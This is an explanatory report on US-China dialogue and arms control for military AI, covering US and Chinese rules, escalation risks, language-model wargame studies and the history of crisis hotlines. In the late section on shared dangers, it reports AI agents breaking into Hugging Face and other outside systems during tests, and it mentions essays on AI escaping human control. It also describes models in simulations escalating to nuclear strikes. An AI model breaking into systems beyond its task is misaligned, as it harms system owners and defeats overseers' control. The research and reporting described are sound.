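# Cooperation between the United States and China on military AI

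## What counts as military AI, and what forms can cooperation take?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use. It includes programs that sort intelligence or recommend targets, tools for attacking computer networks, and weapons that find and strike targets without further orders. The United States and China lead the world in AI and are each other's main military rival, so most proposals for limiting the dangers of AI in war depend on both.

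In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a direct line for warnings about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). How much such an agreement requires depends on which systems it covers and what counts as taking part.

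### Four kinds of military AI

Decision support is software that recommends actions to a commander, who makes the decision. A prominent American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reported that American forces used it in the US-Israeli war on Iran to collect and analyse data from many sources and to recommend possible operations. In October 2025, Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on the Chinese language model DeepSeek. The researchers said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This is a research result and does not show what Chinese commanders use.

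An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some are decades old. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect, track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor may have only seconds to react. Chinese warships carry the Type 1130 gun for the same purpose. The effort to field uncrewed weapons in large numbers is newer. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for its first operations. China showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large undersea drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. However, many drones have a remote pilot who picks every target, and the parade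 did not show how much these drones can do without one.

Cyber operations use computer code to spy on, disrupt or defend networks. AI can search software for flaws and write code to exploit or repair them. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws on their own. The contest focused on defence, but attackers also need to find flaws. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model in attacks on about thirty organisations. The company judged that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers but did not tie them to China's armed forces, so the case is only an approximate example of military AI.

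Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. AI could help sort warning data or lay out options for a leader who has minutes to decide. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would support such decisions but must never make them. China publishes much less about its system. The two governments reached an understanding in 2024 that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Wang recounts.

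### The American rule: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued by the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Under the directive, designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

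The directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the target, and the weapon may then track it and home in. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means that a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but a weapon sent to look for any tank of a certain model selects its own target and counts as autonomous.

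Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will break off or ask an operator for more input. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

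The directive bans no class of weapon and does not require a person to approve each attack. What it does require depends largely on the word "appropriate", which it leaves undefined. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this wording from the 2012 version without resolving its ambiguities. Officials sometimes make the rule sound stricter than it is. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person must approve each use of force, but a weapon that needed such approval would not meet the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive's categories also depend on intended use. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*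 that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because policy tells operators to use them that way.

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it). One of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) for decision support, from campaign planning to the strike itself. Another, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with AI. The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and the directive is one of these because it is department policy.

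The strategy requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Limits on such uses therefore have to come from law and the department's own policy, which is why the wording of the directive matters.

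That wording is about to change, if it has not changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also places accountability for military AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. In late July, Tan described the update as still pending, so the 2023 text was in force at least until then.

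### The Chinese position: five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

Chinese military writers call the coming form of war "intelligentized", a translation of *zhinenghua*. They hold that computer networks and precision weapons transformed war, and that AI is now transforming it again by speeding up how forces find targets, plan and act. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power outlined one concept that follows from this view, "multi-domain precision warfare". Chinese forces would use big data and AI to find weak points in the American military's network of sensors, commanders and weapons, then strike those points with several services at once.

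This is a theory of how to win, and it gives AI a large role in command. China's public position on human control comes mainly from its diplomacy. The fullest statement is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. China proposed to divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these features:

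- lethality: it carries enough explosive or other means to kill;
- autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

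China suggested a treaty to ban weapons that have all five characteristics. It considers even highly autonomous weapons acceptable if they always stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and their use complies with the laws of war. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate these acceptable weapons.

Because the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, a designer can avoid it by removing one. Armed forces have little use for a weapon that they can neither aim nor stop, so the ban would barely restrict them. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks, also reported that China treated the features as a package. According to the group, Canada asked whether the emphasis on lethality would allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, traces the five features China listed in 2022 to a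 Chinese proposal of 2018. In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, China again backed the Convention as the place to negotiate.

### One weapon that passes both tests

The Phalanx gun shows how far the two positions overlap. It is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 because it selects and engages targets in its automatic mode. The directive exempts it from senior review because its crew can switch it off and it defends a crewed ship against missiles. The crew's ability to stop it is enough to keep it out of the Chinese proposal's "unacceptable" class. It also fires only at objects that match a set pattern of speed and course, and it does not learn. China's Type 1130 would pass for the same reasons.

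Few people object to a gun that shoots at missiles. But suppose a drone searches an area for tanks of a certain model and attacks any it finds, while a distant operator can call it back. American officials would have to review it twice, but they could approve it. Under the Chinese proposal, it would be acceptable if the operator kept control and the attacks complied with the laws of war. If the operator could not call it back, the drone would no longer meet China's conditions for an acceptable weapon. It would also lack two of the features of an unacceptable one, because it attacks only tanks and does not learn. The Chinese paper does not classify such a weapon. The American directive would still allow it, subject to review, because it does not require an operator to supervise an autonomous weapon. Both governments could therefore promise "human control" in good faith and go on to build much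 the same weapons.

Both texts also leave out whole kinds of military AI. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, and the Chinese paper concerns only weapons platforms that carry a lethal payload. Neither covers a program that lists targets for an officer to approve. The US House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

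### Forms of cooperation, from expert talks to alliance

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials who speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and the officials usually attend in a private capacity. Track 2 talks involve only outside experts, such as scholars and retired officers.

Expert talks, whether Track 2 or Track 1.5, are the least demanding form of cooperation because they don't commit either government to anything. Participants can work out definitions or try out proposals that no official could yet put forward, then report to people in power at home, who may ignore them.

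An official dialogue requires each government to keep meeting and to send people with the authority to speak for it, but does not require either government to change what it builds. The AI Dialogue that the two governments set up in September 2026 is such a dialogue, with the stated purpose of exchanging views on risks and benefits. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said at the time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

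The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using "super intelligence" to mean AI of every sort. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) explains that Trump prefers the term to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government's English text has "AI" wherever the American text has "SI", as the two passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The American name can mislead because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

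Confidence-building measures lower the risk that states misread each other, without limiting weapons. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Such measures oblige the parties to do something specific, such as staff and answer a hotline or announce a test in advance. The incident channel of September 2026 is also a confidence-building measure, although Berkowitz notes it is unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other.

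Arms control limits what weapons states build, deploy or use. Each party has to give something up or promise never to acquire it, and usually wants a way to verify that the other side complies. Some treaties don't provide one. For example, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China named as a model for its proposed ban, has no inspection system. The 2024 understanding on nuclear decisions resembles arms control because it concerns the use of weapons, but it is a statement of principle, not a treaty.

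An alliance commits its members to act together, usually by defending one another. NATO members, for example, agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. An alliance of the major AI powers could oblige them to share research and computing power, build defences jointly, or act together against anyone who develops a forbidden system. Arms control lets rivals remain rivals within agreed limits, whereas an alliance would require the United States and China, which now arm largely against each other, to rely on each other for part of their security.

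## Why might two rivals want limits on military AI?

Rivals can want the same limit without trusting each other if some outcomes would hurt both. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range nuclear missile launchers, although each kept aiming those missiles at the other.

Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) made an argument of this sort about military AI in the November 2026 essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, which is about the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It appeared in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. Qing Yuan wrote that AI command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily make a conflict escalate fast. Advocates of limits also describe dangers other than speed.

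### Speed, misplaced trust and false alarms

Suppose American and Chinese ships are watching each other near Taiwan, and each fleet uses software to track the other and propose responses. A Chinese drone turns towards an American destroyer. The American software classifies the turn as an attack and recommends jamming the drone's radio link. The Chinese software classifies the jamming as the start of a strike and recommends readying missiles, which the American software then detects. Each recommendation follows sensibly from the one before, but nobody has checked why the drone turned. Commanders who believe that waiting will let the other side fire first may approve each step within seconds, before either government has time to call the other.

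This chain requires only hurried officers and decision-support software on both sides, not autonomous weapons. Researchers quoted in Defense One (2026) write that the United States, China and Russia are all testing such software in their command structures. They say it shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it, and that officers might then delegate decisions to it. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), an interview with a Chinese news site, AI Safety Connect co-founder Nicolas Miailhe described a "velocity shock" in which AI agents act faster than people can supervise them, and thousands may act together. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely, but only once the two states are already fighting below the nuclear level. If that is right, AI is more likely to escalate a war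 than to start one.

Operators can also gradually come to trust a military AI program too much. After it gives good advice for months, they check it less and lose their own feel for the situation, so they may approve its advice even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew had moments to decide and fired, killing both airmen.

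Training seems to reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, less prone to it than members of the public. Defense One reported that the cadets also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. This is the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and it counts against the idea that soldiers will follow whatever a screen recommends. But the result may not hold for a staff on its third night without sleep. *What is Human in Judgment?* also warns that, even when individuals have good sense, an armed force can write procedures that instruct them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A study that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) found that trust in military AI changes with the person, the stakes they perceive and the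 information the interface displays. Whoever designs the interface can therefore raise or lower an officer's trust without changing the program's accuracy.

A person may also approve every strike but decide little about it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI shifts sensing, targeting and some judgment to the system. Ideally, this gives people more time for larger choices, such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war. When time is short, however, they may do no more than give final approval.

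A mistake would do the most harm in early warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. AI might sort such signals better than the software of 1983, but engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so they have to rely on simulated ones.

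A warning system that looks very accurate can also produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. Any single alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real. An officer who knows that the system is right on 9,999 quiet days out of 10,000 could easily be almost certain that the attack is real. A mistaken launch harms the country it hits as much as a deliberate one, so each side has a stake in how well the other's warning system works.

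### Racing and spread

The pressure to field systems before they are ready comes from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. For example, the Pentagon might buy drone swarms to defend Taiwan. Chinese planners couldn't be sure the swarms would be used only for defense, so they would order their own, and American planners would see that order as proof that they were right to buy theirs. The political scientist Robert Jervis described how such spirals of hostility can grow from harmless beginnings because leaders misread each other's intentions.

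Testing takes months, and a state that fears falling behind will be tempted to skip some of it. The Pentagon openly stated this preference in its January 2026 strategy, which ranked slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and that gives Chinese planners a reason to hurry too. In 张's interview, Miailhe argued that if one party refuses any restraint, other countries have little motive to slow down alone. But when a swarm fails or attacks its own side, the state that fielded it is the first to suffer, so every armed force has some reason to test regardless of what its rival does.

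AI can spread to third parties because software is easy to copy. Once a company publishes a model or a thief steals one, a group that could never have built it can use it. According to 青原, criminals used AI in 2026 to mount automated attacks on water and power systems in a number of cities around the world, and the attacks were traced to several countries. A group could use a Chinese model to attack an American power grid, or an American model to attack a Chinese one, and neither government can cut off the supply of models alone. During a period of tension, either government might also mistake such an attack for one by the other's armed forces.

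### What happened when language models played the crisis

Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure some of these dangers by having language models, the programs behind chatbots, play governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited attempt, simulated eight invented nations, all run by copies of one model, dealing with each other for 14 turns. On each turn a nation could take several of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran the game ten times for each of five models in each of three opening scenarios.

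All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the 14 turns, even in the scenario that began with no conflict. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Military capacity grew under every model. Nuclear strikes were rare. In the peaceful scenario, they made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. They gave the nations conflicting goals, which may account for part of the hostility, and the models are now several generations old.

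That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulating such teams, responded to the same fictional crisis. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a mass of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The players, acting as advisers to the president, first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and kills Chinese militia members, and the players plan what to do next.

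GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The differences matter more than the overlap, because a model can match people on many small actions and differ on the one that starts a war. GPT-3.5, for example, was more likely than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon run fully automatically. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the models did. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony", so a president who asked such a program for a debate would hear mostly one opinion.

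Another Taiwan game, held in December 2023 and described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), had the opposite result. People played China against two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one run by AI. The human council kept escalating and signalling that it would confront China directly, while the AI council played defensively and tried to keep the conflict small. The National Security Institute nevertheless judged the AI too unreliable to depend on without more such games. This was a single exercise, but it shows that AI models do not always escalate.

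More recent models reason far better about strategy but are still not peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game randomly replaced some actions with more violent ones, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

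At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed off only a quarter of the time. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions. Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a time limit, but when a deadline meant certain defeat, it escalated and won three-quarters of its games.

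The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won outright, so a concession could only lose ground. In a real war, leaders would also lose cities and armies, not just points. The results also depended on which models played. In a scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack within 16 turns, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Players can therefore resist the pressure of the security dilemma, at least in a game.

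In a much larger test, models gave advice and no score was kept. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varying the decision-maker's country. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Payne's figure is based on games and these are based on single answers, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that models choose far more violence in a contest that rewards boldness than when they are simply asked for advice.

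The models' inconsistency is more worrying for a military staff. When the same crisis question was run five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once will see a confident recommendation and no sign that another run might contradict it. Advice also depended on which country the models were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The models' country of origin explained little, since GLM, the most escalatory of the eight, and ERNIE, the least, are both Chinese.

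On the same benchmark's arms control questions, GLM and Google's Gemini declined to cooperate about 70% of the time. The format probably exaggerates that rate. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of these questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed conditional cooperation. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and all its questions are in English.

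The language an AI model works in can greatly affect its military advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese rather than English cut launch recommendations from 93% to 37%. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. The scenario is a board game in which launching always wins, and the study did not test Chinese. Still, it suggests that the same model might give American and Chinese staffs different advice.

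These games can show how particular models respond to particular prompts, which is useful to know before anyone puts one into a command post, but not how often real crises would escalate. An article in War on the Rocks argues that language models playing wargames provide data about the models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflict. Rank, rivalries, fear and a duty to obey the law affect a real military staff, which would also normally use a system set up with its own documents and safeguards. Researchers don't know why the models escalate, as League and Dawson (2026) concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after running their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. Until someone finds the cause, a model that behaved well in testing may not do so in a new crisis.

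### The case against limits

Military AI could help prevent some deadly human mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Software that made the correct reading harder to ignore might have saved the passengers. Better sensors and more precise weapons could also spare bystanders, and a government that can see what its rival's forces are doing has less reason to assume the worst.

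Some evidence supports this view. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes a US Air Force experiment in which the best of several AI tools drew up plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. But this comparison uses only the best tool, on a planning task where speed and accuracy are easy to score. Judging whether an opponent is bluffing is a different skill. Precision can also frighten a rival. If AI helped one country find the other's missile submarines, the second country would have reason to fire early in a crisis, before it lost them.

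The other objection is that a government that expects to win an arms race gains little by stopping it. American officials may expect to win because of their lead in chips, and Chinese officials because of their factories. Each side would then see a limit as a favour to the other.

### Two games

Simple game theory helps sort these arguments. Suppose each state chooses either to race or to hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers rank the results for the state choosing, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

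| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing earns 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing earns 2 instead of 1. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. Trust doesn't help in a single round, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does best by racing.

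Repetition can help sustain restraint. Suppose the states play round after round, and each holds back until the other races, after which both race in every round. A state that cheats gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). These losses at least match the gain when *d* is one half or more, so the state does at least as well by holding back. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, *d* must be at least 0.71, which is why detection matters so much to any agreement.

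The assurance game swaps the top two results, so that joint restraint is better than racing alone. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back then earns 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore at least as good when *p* is at least 50%. Two states that each think the other will probably hold back will both do so and get their best result, but if each puts the chance slightly below 50%, both will race even though they would both prefer joint restraint.

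The 50% threshold depends on how bad it is to be the only state holding back. If that result were a disaster worth −2 instead of 1, each state would need to be 80% sure that the other would hold back. This illustrates the security dilemma. The more a state stands to lose by misplaced trust, the more reassurance it needs before it stops arming.

Nuclear early warning looks most like the assurance game, or a game in which cooperation is even easier. Neither country gains from a system that might launch by mistake, and each is safer if the other's system is reliable. A government may even do best to keep people in charge of launch decisions whatever its rival does. In that case, an agreement requires it to give up nothing and mainly reassures the other side. The spread of AI to criminals and terrorists is a similar problem, since lax safeguards in either country put both at risk.

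Competition for ordinary battlefield advantage is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. A navy that finds and hits targets faster than its opponent may win, and it would like to be the only one with that ability. Promises to give up such tools are therefore the hardest to keep. Escalation at machine speed partly resembles both games. Before a crisis, each side wants the faster system, but once one begins, both may wish they had agreed to slow down.

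What leaders want for untested systems depends on what they expect those systems to do. If they expect a hastily built system to work, they will most want to race while the rival holds back, but if they expect it to fail dangerously, they will most want both countries to hold back. A country confident of winning may prefer a race to joint restraint, in which case it would reject any agreement on equal terms. Much of the argument over limits is therefore about what officials think AI will do.

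### Do officials on both sides see a shared danger?

Several events in 2026 gave both governments reason to want limits. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company judged that the models had acted recklessly but found no attempt to hide what they did. None of these agents were military, but a government attacked by a stray agent would have trouble telling that from a deliberate attack by a rival. The two governments agreed to set up the incident channel that September, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the break-ins prompted it.

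In a *Qiushi* essay, 青原 wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, but named no particular incident. 青原 also wrote that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI's abilities grow rapidly, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. According to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI down. However, China's AI safety framework of September 2026 includes similar concerns. Miailhe told 张 that it explicitly names loss of control and malicious users as risks.

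According to jacquesthibs, Trump said after meeting Xi in November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The Pentagon's preference for speed could be compatible with this if Trump wants protection against accidents and the Pentagon wants to win.

The two governments may also fear different things. In September 2026 China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering" about AI destroying humanity, according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. That fear gives a government good reason to discuss forged videos and criminal hackers, but less reason to accept limits on its own armed forces.

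青原's advice fits that reading. The essay blames unnamed countries' export controls for reducing trust between the great powers and so stalling cooperation on military AI. It recommends building trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and lists autonomous weapons only as a topic for long-term dialogue.

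## How well have US-China military and arms talks worked?

American and Chinese officers have had a formal way to discuss dangerous encounters since 1998, long before AI was part of the problem. Crisis communication arrangements between the two countries have mostly failed when they were needed. In the clearest failure, a telephone line existed, but Chinese officials chose not to use it.

### The 1998 agreement and the 2001 collision

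In 1994, aircraft from an American carrier tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and China sent up fighters in response. The two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, partly to avoid more such encounters. Under it, the two militaries normally meet once a year to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement does not set rules for ships and aircraft or give either side a number to call in an emergency.

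On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a report for the US Congress, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), held the 24 crew members for 11 days while President Jiang Zemin demanded an apology and compensation. In the first hours, Chinese officials did not return calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, even though he was a retired admiral who had dealt with Chinese generals for years.

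Diplomats ended the standoff with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance. The two militaries did not meet under the 1998 agreement until the crew was home. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, later wrote that the agreement's limits were clear only three years after it was signed.

Better communication might have freed the crew sooner, but it probably would not have prevented the collision. According to Kan, Chinese pilots had begun aggressively intercepting American surveillance flights in December 2000. The United States holds that international law allows such flights outside a country's territorial airspace, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. China objects to them well beyond that limit. Officers at an annual safety meeting can explain their countries' positions to each other,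 but they can't settle the disagreement.

### The telephone link of 2008

In November 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited Beijing, the PLA agreed to a hotline that the United States had wanted for years. Later that month, according to Kan, China refused to let American minesweepers in distress enter port at Hong Kong and turned away the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, whose sailors had planned to meet their families there for Thanksgiving. The hotline, called the Defense Telephone Link, opened in 2008 for secure calls between the two militaries.

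The defense telephone link did little to change how the two militaries behaved at sea. Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, in March 2009, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) cited this as evidence that military talks had limited value. In 2015 the two sides negotiated an annex to "improve and normalize" use of the link in a crisis, which suggests that its use was still not normal after seven years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) reported that some observers still found China reluctant to use the link or commit to crisis procedures.

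Part of the difficulty is how the PLA makes decisions. A senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told Semafor that superiors in Beijing must approve everything the PLA says, at any level. A Chinese commander who answers a hotline call may therefore not be allowed to say anything. Such delays matter more as software speeds up decisions. Although a hotline that takes hours to produce an answer can help free a captured crew, it is too slow to stop two fleets whose commanders are approving an AI system's recommendations within seconds.

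### The memoranda of 2014

In 2014 the two defence ministries signed two memoranda of understanding. In the first, they agreed to notify each other of major military activities, such as changes of policy or strategy, and to let each other observe exercises. The second sets out rules for ships that meet at sea, and a 2015 annex extended them to aircraft. Under the rules, crews should keep a safe distance, talk by radio and avoid acts that look like the start of an attack, such as aiming weapons. Both memoranda are voluntary.

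Officials on both sides have argued that the encounter rules work, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the Pentagon publicised at least nine incidents between American and Chinese aircraft over the South China Sea from March to May 2020. Both can be true, since most encounters may pass without incident and neither military publishes a full count of the safe ones. Later figures are harder to reconcile with effective rules. In October 2023, the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole previous decade, though the rules had not changed in that time.

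*US sees wins in China summit but tumultuous year looms* (Tandon, 2023) quotes Jacob Stokes, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes said that military channels are the right place to deal with miscalculations and accidents, but that the main problem is PLA behaviour that seems intentional. A pilot ordered to frighten off a surveillance plane already knows the safe distance. For military AI, this means that a rule about drones could reduce accidental collisions, but would do much less about a drone whose operator deliberately flies it too close.

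Regular contact was also shrinking. The number of military contacts that the Pentagon reported fell from a peak of 41 in 2014 to no more than 20 a year during Trump's first term. The maritime talks planned for December 2020 did not take place, and each side blamed the other.

### The calls of October 2020 and January 2021

The best example of a channel that worked is from October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election. Reports circulated in China that the United States might use armed drones to attack islands that China claims in the South China Sea. The Pentagon denied this through military channels, and China's defence ministry publicly acknowledged the denial.

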